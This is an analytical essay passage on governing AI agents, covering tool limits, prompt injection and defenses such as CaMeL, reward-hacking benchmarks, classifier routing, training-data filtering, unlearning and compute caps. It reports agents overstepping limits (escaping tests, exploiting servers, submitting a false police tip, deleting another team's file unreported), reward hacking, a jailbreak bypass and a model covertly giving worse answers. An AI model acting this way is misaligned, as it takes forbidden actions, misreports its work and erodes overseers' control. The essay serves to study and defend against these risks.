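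Unequal treatment is harder to catch. If patients who write in poor English wait nine days on average and everyone else waits six, no single booking breaks a rule. The clinic would have to compare waiting times across groups, as it should with human receptionists.

Tool limits also help against the excluded harms when a supplier swaps in a far more capable model that a domain gate would fail to flag. With these two tools, the new model could still choose from only 19,200 bookings. But it would be better at finding flaws in the software that enforces the limits, so the clinic has to keep testing that software as models improve.

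### Adding a browser or a code runner

The clinic might next give the agent a third tool, a web browser, to check whether a patient's insurer covers an appointment. Most websites accept input as well as displaying pages, so the agent could also send messages, submit forms, open accounts and buy things. Adding this one tool means that nobody can count the agent's possible actions any more.

A code runner lets the agent write and run programs, which would help when a doctor falls ill and the clinic has to rearrange a week of appointments. In a sandbox that contains only a copy of the calendar, these programs could do little more than calculate. With access to the clinic's network, they could do much of what a programmer at the same computer could do, so the limits on the booking tool would hardly matter.

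An agent restricted to a few tools can suddenly become general again when it is given a browser or a way to run code, because the model already knows how websites and programming languages work. A small program trained only to fill calendars couldn't use either one. A regulator who approves a tool-restricted agent should therefore approve the list of tools along with the model, and treat the agent as a new product whenever a tool is added.

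### Prompt injection

Tool limits restrict what an agent can do, but an outsider may still influence which permitted actions it takes. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. For example, a letter from another hospital might include an instruction to cancel Friday's appointments, and an agent that can cancel appointments may follow it.

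Language models are vulnerable because they receive the developer's rules, the patient's message and the contents of the letter as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts they should obey. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but current language models don't separate the two as firmly.

Training has made attacks less likely to succeed, but some still do. In spring 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute in which people tried to make agents misbehave. They succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per cent, across 22 models. In a November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4 per cent for the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These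 competitions include jailbreaks, in which the user persuades a model to break its rules, as well as prompt injections.

An attacker can automate the attempts, so even a low success rate can make an eventual success likely. If each of 1,000 attempts has an independent 0.3 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets to whoever wrote the text. The scheduling agent reads strangers' messages and replies to them, so it already has the last two, which is the reason to keep patients' names out of the calendar tool. If the tool included them, a patient could ask who was coming in on Friday,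 and the clinic would be relying on the model to refuse.

### What protection costs

Some researchers accept that a prompt injection may succeed and design the rest of the system to limit the damage. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a defense developed at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that separates planning from reading untrusted data.

Suppose a receptionist asks a scheduling agent to find the hospital's letter about Mrs Khan and book the follow-up appointment it recommends. CaMeL would handle the request in three steps:

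1. One model sees the receptionist's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that finds the letter, extracts the date and makes the booking.
2. A second model reads the letter and returns the date. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against the clinic's rules.

If the letter contains an instruction to cancel Friday's appointments, nothing happens, because the program has no cancellation step and the model that read the instruction can't act. The letter could still give the wrong date, because CaMeL protects the plan but doesn't ensure that the letter's information is true.

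Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, but it had to process nearly three times as much text. It also can't carry out some reasonable requests, such as "Do whatever the letter asks", because its planner has to write the plan without reading the letter.

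The loss of performance is much larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a model plan every possible branch of a task before it saw the screen. Their system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. A malicious page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, so the system needed further defences.

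Protecting an agent requires little sacrifice when developers can list its tools and predict its steps, as in the clinic, but much more in the open-ended work for which people most want a general agent. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a secure assistant with a browser.

### Claude on real websites

In several incidents in 2026, agents had or acquired much more access than the scheduling agent. In July a group of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

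On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

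Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

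Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This complicates the approach of restricting tools, because the more tightly a developer restricts an agent, the more often it will face a task that it can't complete within the rules. A good design would give the agent an easy and acceptable way to give up. The scheduling agent, for instance, could have a third tool that passes the conversation to a receptionist, and its tests should include requests that it can't fulfil.

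Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports. The White House took a harsher view of the incidents than Anthropic. A statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) refers to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and says that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. In the Philadelphia case, that was about two months after the event, so monitoring had not substituted for prevention.

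Isolation can fail through human error. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a cybersecurity evaluation connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It then attacked real systems, apparently believing they were part of the exercise.

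Better information might not have prevented this. Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. In its assessment, Anthropic also notes that its models stuck to the exercises they were given and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably right about the attacks, but a blocked task is enough to prompt persistence, and tasks are often blocked in ordinary work.

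Anthropic has since added a check of the kind that a tool-restricted agent needs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, used to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because a classifier can miss attempts, it is useful alongside a closed network connection but a poor substitute for one.

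These cases count heavily against giving an agent a browser and relying on its judgement about which forms to submit, but they count little against the two-tool scheduling agent, which cannot open a police website.

### Cheating rates

If restrictions are imperfect, it matters how often an agent tries to get around them. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's public tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, measures "reward hacking", in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

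The results for seven of the 20 models, taken from Gray Swan and InternetUA, show how wide the spread is.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
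| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are far too large to be noise, and the tests were the same for every model. A clinic choosing a model for an agent has good reason to prefer one near the top, but it should check the exact model, because Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

The scores are much less useful for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to work alone. Each is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8 per cent by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled the clinic's work, the average would greatly understate how often the agent might cheat there. Gray Swan also keeps the contents of the tests it writes private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from judging whether a particular shortcut should count as cheating.

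Rates in tests also don't carry over directly to real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a wrong explanation made them worse. Gray Swan's figures could therefore overstate how often agents cheat at work. They could also understate it for agents in unusual jobs, since 25 scenarios can't cover many of those.

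Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, and a careful buyer would act on it, but the benchmark measures only the cheating. The harm a shortcut can do depends on the agent's permissions. The agent that deleted another team's file could not have done so with a tool that could delete only its own team's files.

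### Whether agents should ever be fully autonomous

Four researchers at Hugging Face would set a firm upper limit on what agents may do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase as people give up control to a system. They describe five levels, based on how much of a program's behaviour the model decides:

| Level | What the model decides |
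|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code |

Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", because complete freedom to do this could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They could accept the scheduling agent, which would be a multi-step agent at most. Adding a code runner with access to the clinic's network would move it to the top level, which fits the earlier conclusion that this one tool makes the limits on the other tools irrelevant. A code runner inside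 a good sandbox is a less clear case, because the sandbox is itself a predefined constraint.

Their argument has a drawback, which they partly concede by accepting that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance. The usual objection to human control is that approving every step would make an agent much less useful, but the loss depends on the number of steps. Suppose the clinic makes 200 bookings a day and each takes a receptionist three minutes, for a total of ten hours. Approving the agent's bookings at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, so the clinic would keep more than 90 per cent of the time saved. A coding agent might take 400 small steps in an hour. Approving those at 15 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, so the programmer might save no time by using the agent.

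People who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests also stop reading them, so they are likely to approve a dangerous one too. Isolating the agent can remove many of these requests. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running its coding agent in a sandbox had reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. The agent could work freely inside the sandbox because its mistakes couldn't spread outside it.

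This suggests reserving human approval for actions that leave the sandbox or are hard to reverse. The scheduling agent can make ordinary bookings alone, since a patient or receptionist can easily change them. If the clinic later lets it cancel other people's appointments, a receptionist should approve each cancellation. Utah has been more cautious with its prescription pilot, where a wrong drug can do irreversible harm.

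## Withholding dangerous skills from general models

If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, regulators have a good reason to let them drive unsupervised. The same reasoning fails for a model that breaks into computers better than people do, because a criminal can do more damage with a more skilled model. A rule of releasing AI wherever it outperforms people therefore needs an exception for skills that are dangerous when misused. Developers also need some way to offer a general model without those skills.

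### When better performance raises the risk

A simple formula shows where the rule reverses. Suppose a share *m* of a system's users want to cause harm, and the system succeeds at what its user wants with probability *s*. Failing an honest user causes harm *F*, and succeeding for a malicious one causes harm *M*. The average harm per use is

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*) × *F* + *m* × *s* × *M*.

Raising *s* reduces this total only if *m* × *M* is smaller than (1 − *m*) × *F*. This is nearly always true for a robotaxi, since a malicious passenger gains very little from a car that drives well. But suppose helping a criminal break into a company does 10,000 times as much harm as failing to help an honest programmer. Better performance then raises the total once about one user in 10,000 is a criminal. If the ratio is a million to one, as it might be for a biological weapon, the threshold is about one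 malicious user in a million, or 100 people for a company with 100 million users.

Nobody can measure *M* well, so these ratios are only illustrations. The formula is still useful because it separates the things a developer can change. Vetting users lowers *m*. Blocking certain requests lowers *s* for those requests, and removing a skill from the model lowers *s* for everybody. *F* can also be large, for instance when the honest user is defending a hospital's network, so withholding a hacking skill from everyone harms people too.

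Biology is the clearest case in which outperforming experts is a reason to restrict an AI system, whereas in driving it would be an argument for letting the system operate independently. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

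### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model with unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations received the model and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their systems.

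Two months later Anthropic released a newer model under two names. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards on. The company also planned a separate programme that would lift the biology safeguards, but not the cybersecurity ones, for a small number of biologists. This is a licensing scheme with a private company as the regulator. Unlike a robotaxi permit, the licence depends on who the user is, because nobody doubts that the model can do the work.

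People disagreed about whether the hacking skills justified this much caution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding software flaws from turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to exploit known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

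The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to the maintainers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. If that is right, the model improved most clearly in the skill that attackers need most, which supports Anthropic's decision to hold it back.

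A jump of seven months also roughly suggests how long one company's restraint can matter. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored about as well as Mythos Preview in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), although Epoch AI thinks some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Models with published weights take longer to catch up. In 2025, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking, and the gap has since narrowed. According to The Decoder, AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, a more modest aim than permanently keeping the skill from criminals.

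By December the skill had advanced a long way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in.

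AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the result shows what a company has to withhold, not what its customers can do. The test was also easier than a real attack, partly because no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But most of these limits concern the defenders, and many real companies have weaker defences than AISI's network did.

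### How routing works

Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers, which check both what the user asks for and what the model writes. If a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to copying Claude's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

When Anthropic sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, someone who asks an innocent question about cells still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic can flag more requests. This is safe only while the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill. The fallback models have been improving too, and by August the one for biology was Opus 5, so a developer has to test each new model before using it as a fallback.

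Dangerous requests are hard to filter because they are rare. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two settings of the same classifier when 100 of every million requests come from attackers.

| Setting | Attackers' requests it misses | Harmless requests it reroutes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 40,000 |
| Loose | 10 | 6,000 |

Even on the strict setting, the classifier reroutes about 400 harmless requests for every one it stops from an attacker. Anthropic chose to be strict. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and says it made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

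The day after the launch, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train the biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology downgrades by about 85 per cent. Patients could again ask about their test results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology and drug development.

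That update did not necessarily make Fable less safe, because a better classifier can produce fewer false alarms and also miss less harmful content. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content. Outsiders would want to see how often it misses such content, alongside the 85 per cent figure.

### A bypass and its consequences

Classifiers also miss some harmful content, sometimes because a user has found a jailbreak. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

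Within days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

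Anthropic says the bypass only reached into the safety margin. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is a strong argument that the bypass gave nobody a new means of attack. It also makes the remedy look a little odd, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8, which could also produce the demonstration. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, so the fix inconveniences programmers even though, on Anthropic's account, the problem was never very dangerous.

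*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a Windows on Theory essay by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, argues that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. An attacker needs to get past a refusal only once but, if monitored, has to avoid suspicion with every request. If each of 50 requests has an independent 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. An alarm that only an investigator sees can also be far more sensitive than a block, because false alarms don't interrupt honest users.

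Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Barak concedes that this reduces privacy. Detection also can't catch attackers who run a model on their own computers.

### Filtering the training data

Routing leaves the skill in the model, so anyone who steals the weights gets it without the classifiers. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with certain biology removed.

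Their fuller method has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a list and keeps the roughly nine in ten documents that contain fewer than two of them. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checks the rest and discards those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document the search flags, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

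O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model has knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The models did poorly on these questions and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models' resistance to relearning is the more impressive result. Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, but a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can restore it. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That would matter most to a developer who publishes weights, since anyone can then retrain the model.

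A filtered model can still use the missing information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool, as the scheduling agent's browser illustrated. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and even the unfiltered one got only about half the questions right, where guessing would get a quarter. Filtering may be less effective on a much stronger model, which may be able to work out what the missing documents say from ordinary biology. When Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although nobody had explicitly trained them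 for the task.

Hacking is an even worse candidate for withholding. The Decoder reports that AISI regards the hacking skills it first saw in Mythos as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still have a model that can work out exactly why a program fails.

### What else disappears

The useful knowledge most at risk is closely related to the dangerous knowledge being withheld, so preserving a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects is only limited reassurance. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A model that knew nothing about toxins would not have helped them develop it.

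A crude filter also discards a lot of ordinary science. In the last stage of training in *Deep Ignorance*, the word search alone removed 9.4 per cent of the documents, while the classifier would have removed only 5.0 per cent. The classifier would have kept nearly half of the text that the word search removed.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This weakened the unwanted ability just as much and did less harm to related ones. Filtering also worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. These results are encouraging, but even their largest model was tiny by current standards,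 and the experiment tested knowledge of medicine more than the ability to plan and carry out a project.

### Unlearning

A developer who discovers a dangerous skill after training may try to remove it from the finished model, which is called unlearning, rather than start again. In one common approach, the developer trains the model on both dangerous and ordinary text, scrambling its internal processing of the dangerous text while keeping its processing of the ordinary text unchanged.

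A model may stop showing knowledge that it still has. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a collection of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked about others that couldn't be deduced from those. The retraining restored 88 per cent of the model's original accuracy on the other facts, when it should not have helped if the information had gone.

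Unlearning is therefore a reasonable extra safeguard for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where users can't retrain the weights, but a poor one for a model whose weights are public. It is also a kind of narrow fine-tuning, so it might cause emergent misalignment, which is a reason to test the model's behaviour on other subjects afterwards.

### Novices in a laboratory

All these measures have drawbacks, so it matters whether general models help people do dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both then attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory.

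AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

This trial is better evidence than any quiz, because participants had to handle the materials themselves and much of laboratory work depends on practice. But so few people finished that a rough 95 per cent interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a fall of more than three quarters to nearly a threefold rise. The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025, well before Mythos, whereas Anthropic's stated concern in 2026 includes well-resourced groups that already employ scientists. It is a good reason to doubt that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a weapons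 maker, but it doesn't show how much Fable without its safeguards would help a trained virologist.

### AI research as a narrow skill

AI research is the hardest skill to classify, because a system could be narrow in that it does nothing else, yet still produce general systems. Some people see this as an opportunity, and Barak describes their plan to build an AI that is superhuman at AI research, have it work out how to make AI safe, and only then deploy general AI. The plan relies on a single narrow system, which its supporters hope will be easier to control than an AI that does everything.

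Barak doubts that the order would hold. AI improves unevenly and many companies deploy it at once, so there will be no gap between the arrival of an expert AI researcher and the wide use of powerful agents. Even a narrow researcher would need to browse the web and install other people's software, which would give attackers a way in. He also expects safety to come from extensive work on monitoring and infrastructure rather than from one discovery, and some of that work has to happen before the AI researcher exists.

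Events in 2026, when the public was already using general models, fit the first objection well. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

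The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. When METR included other developers' models in its benchmark analysis, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

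If the rate has roughly doubled, regulators would have to repeat their domain tests twice as often. Vetting users doesn't solve this problem, because even an honest researcher who makes a model more capable also makes it better at hacking and biology.

At launch, Anthropic tried to withhold this skill from its customers by having Fable secretly give worse help to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated in the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or measure its abilities. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy the day after the launch. Fable now openly hands such requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with requests about hacking.

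But the acceleration METR measured was among Anthropic's own staff, and no such limit affected them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In AI research, the company that benefits from crossing the threshold also holds most of the evidence about whether it has, whereas a driverless-car company has to report its crashes to a regulator.

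## Whether the order could be enforced

Putting narrow AI first requires somebody outside the AI companies who can see what they are building and stop it. Governments would have to enforce the strict version together, probably by limiting computing power. Regulators of particular fields could enforce the licensing version, and some already do. The preference version depends mostly on buyers.

### Caps on computing power

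Anyone can copy software, but training a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce and fairly easy to count. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Aguirre would use this bottleneck to limit general AI. He measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Aguirre proposes two caps. The total computation behind any AI output, including the model's training, could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any model had used by March 2025. A model also could not run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so about 100,000 would reach the speed cap. A cluster of that size would reach the cap on total computation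 in 10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days.

Under Aguirre's counting rules, a distilled model's total computation includes the computation used to train its teacher. A company therefore couldn't get under the caps by training a forbidden model and selling a smaller one distilled from it. Most narrow systems would fall well below the caps. AlphaFold, for example, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

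The chips could help with enforcement. A regulator could license a cluster for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chips would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing the chip's replies to signed messages. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.

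Aguirre would begin with the US government asking companies to pause any training run above the cap. Compulsory registration would follow, then an agreement with China and other countries under a new international agency. Unlike the request, these later steps need legal powers. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* concludes that the US government could not fully oversee AI hardware, training and release under its existing authority. Congress would probably have to pass a law.

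### What a cap can detect

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that computation appeals to regulators because they can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. But it is much less reliable as a guide to what a model can do. A huge weather model could exceed Aguirre's cap while a small general agent stayed below it. The cap would put narrow systems first only because they usually use less computation.

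*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws based on training computation could face serious problems as "reasoning" models improve by other means. Aguirre's caps address this better than a limit on pretraining would, because they also cover later training and the computation used to run a model.

More efficient training is harder to deal with. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He admits that a cap would not be useful for long if the most capable systems improved at the same rate. The next table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today.

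| Years from now | Computation needed for the same ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 10²³ |
| 20 | 10¹⁹ |

To keep this ability out of reach, the international agency would have to lower its cap as training became more efficient. After five years the cap would be down to the level at which Aguirre now wants reporting to begin. After 20 years, the length of the ban in *A Narrow Path*, a single H100 could do the training in about three hours. Efficiency may well not improve so fast for so long, and a figure from image recognition is not a forecast for general agents. But even half that progress, measured in powers of ten, would bring the cap down to about 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in under two weeks. Aguirre's plan avoids intrusive surveillance by monitoring only large clusters, and that would no longer be enough. He defends the caps as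 a way to gain time, which is a more modest aim than a permanent ban.

### The backstops in *A Narrow Path*

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that computation is only a proxy for intelligence, though the best one available. *A Narrow Path* therefore adds a test against people who work remotely. If a model outperforms them at their jobs, regulators would treat it as having crossed the computation threshold, however little computation it used. This would catch a sudden gain in efficiency, but only after the model exists, by which time someone could have stolen or misused it.

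The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, so that inspectors can calculate a "breakout time", as they do for nuclear weapons. Under an illustrative limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a data centre that secretly started a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to finish it. Ten data centres working together could in theory finish in under four months. Miotti points out that slow connections between distant sites make this inefficient, and he would rely on monitoring and sanctions to deter it.

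An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would carry out the inspections. Member countries would share the results of a joint AI laboratory, which would give them a reason to stay. Critics of such plans fear authoritarian control over technology. Miotti replies that private citizens are already forbidden to build nuclear weapons, and that governments will need more surveillance to contain powerful AI the further it spreads.

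*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a more direct way to deal with efficiency. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. The research ban would slow the decline in the table above, but it would be far harder to verify than a cap. Inspectors can detect a large data centre from its electricity use, but a better training method may fit on a few pages and be easy to hide.

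### Liability and safety tiers

A cap high enough to allow useful general models might also allow dangerous ones, so Aguirre would add strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers would have to pay for any harm such a system caused, even if nobody could prove carelessness. The liability would be "joint and several", so every company responsible for the system would be liable, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves.

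A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A system would qualify automatically if credible estimates put its computation at a tenth of the caps or less.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and victims could prove fault in one case in five. The developer's expected bill is $200,000 under ordinary liability and $1 million under strict liability. If restricting the agent to a narrow task would cost $500,000 in lost sales, only strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to do so.

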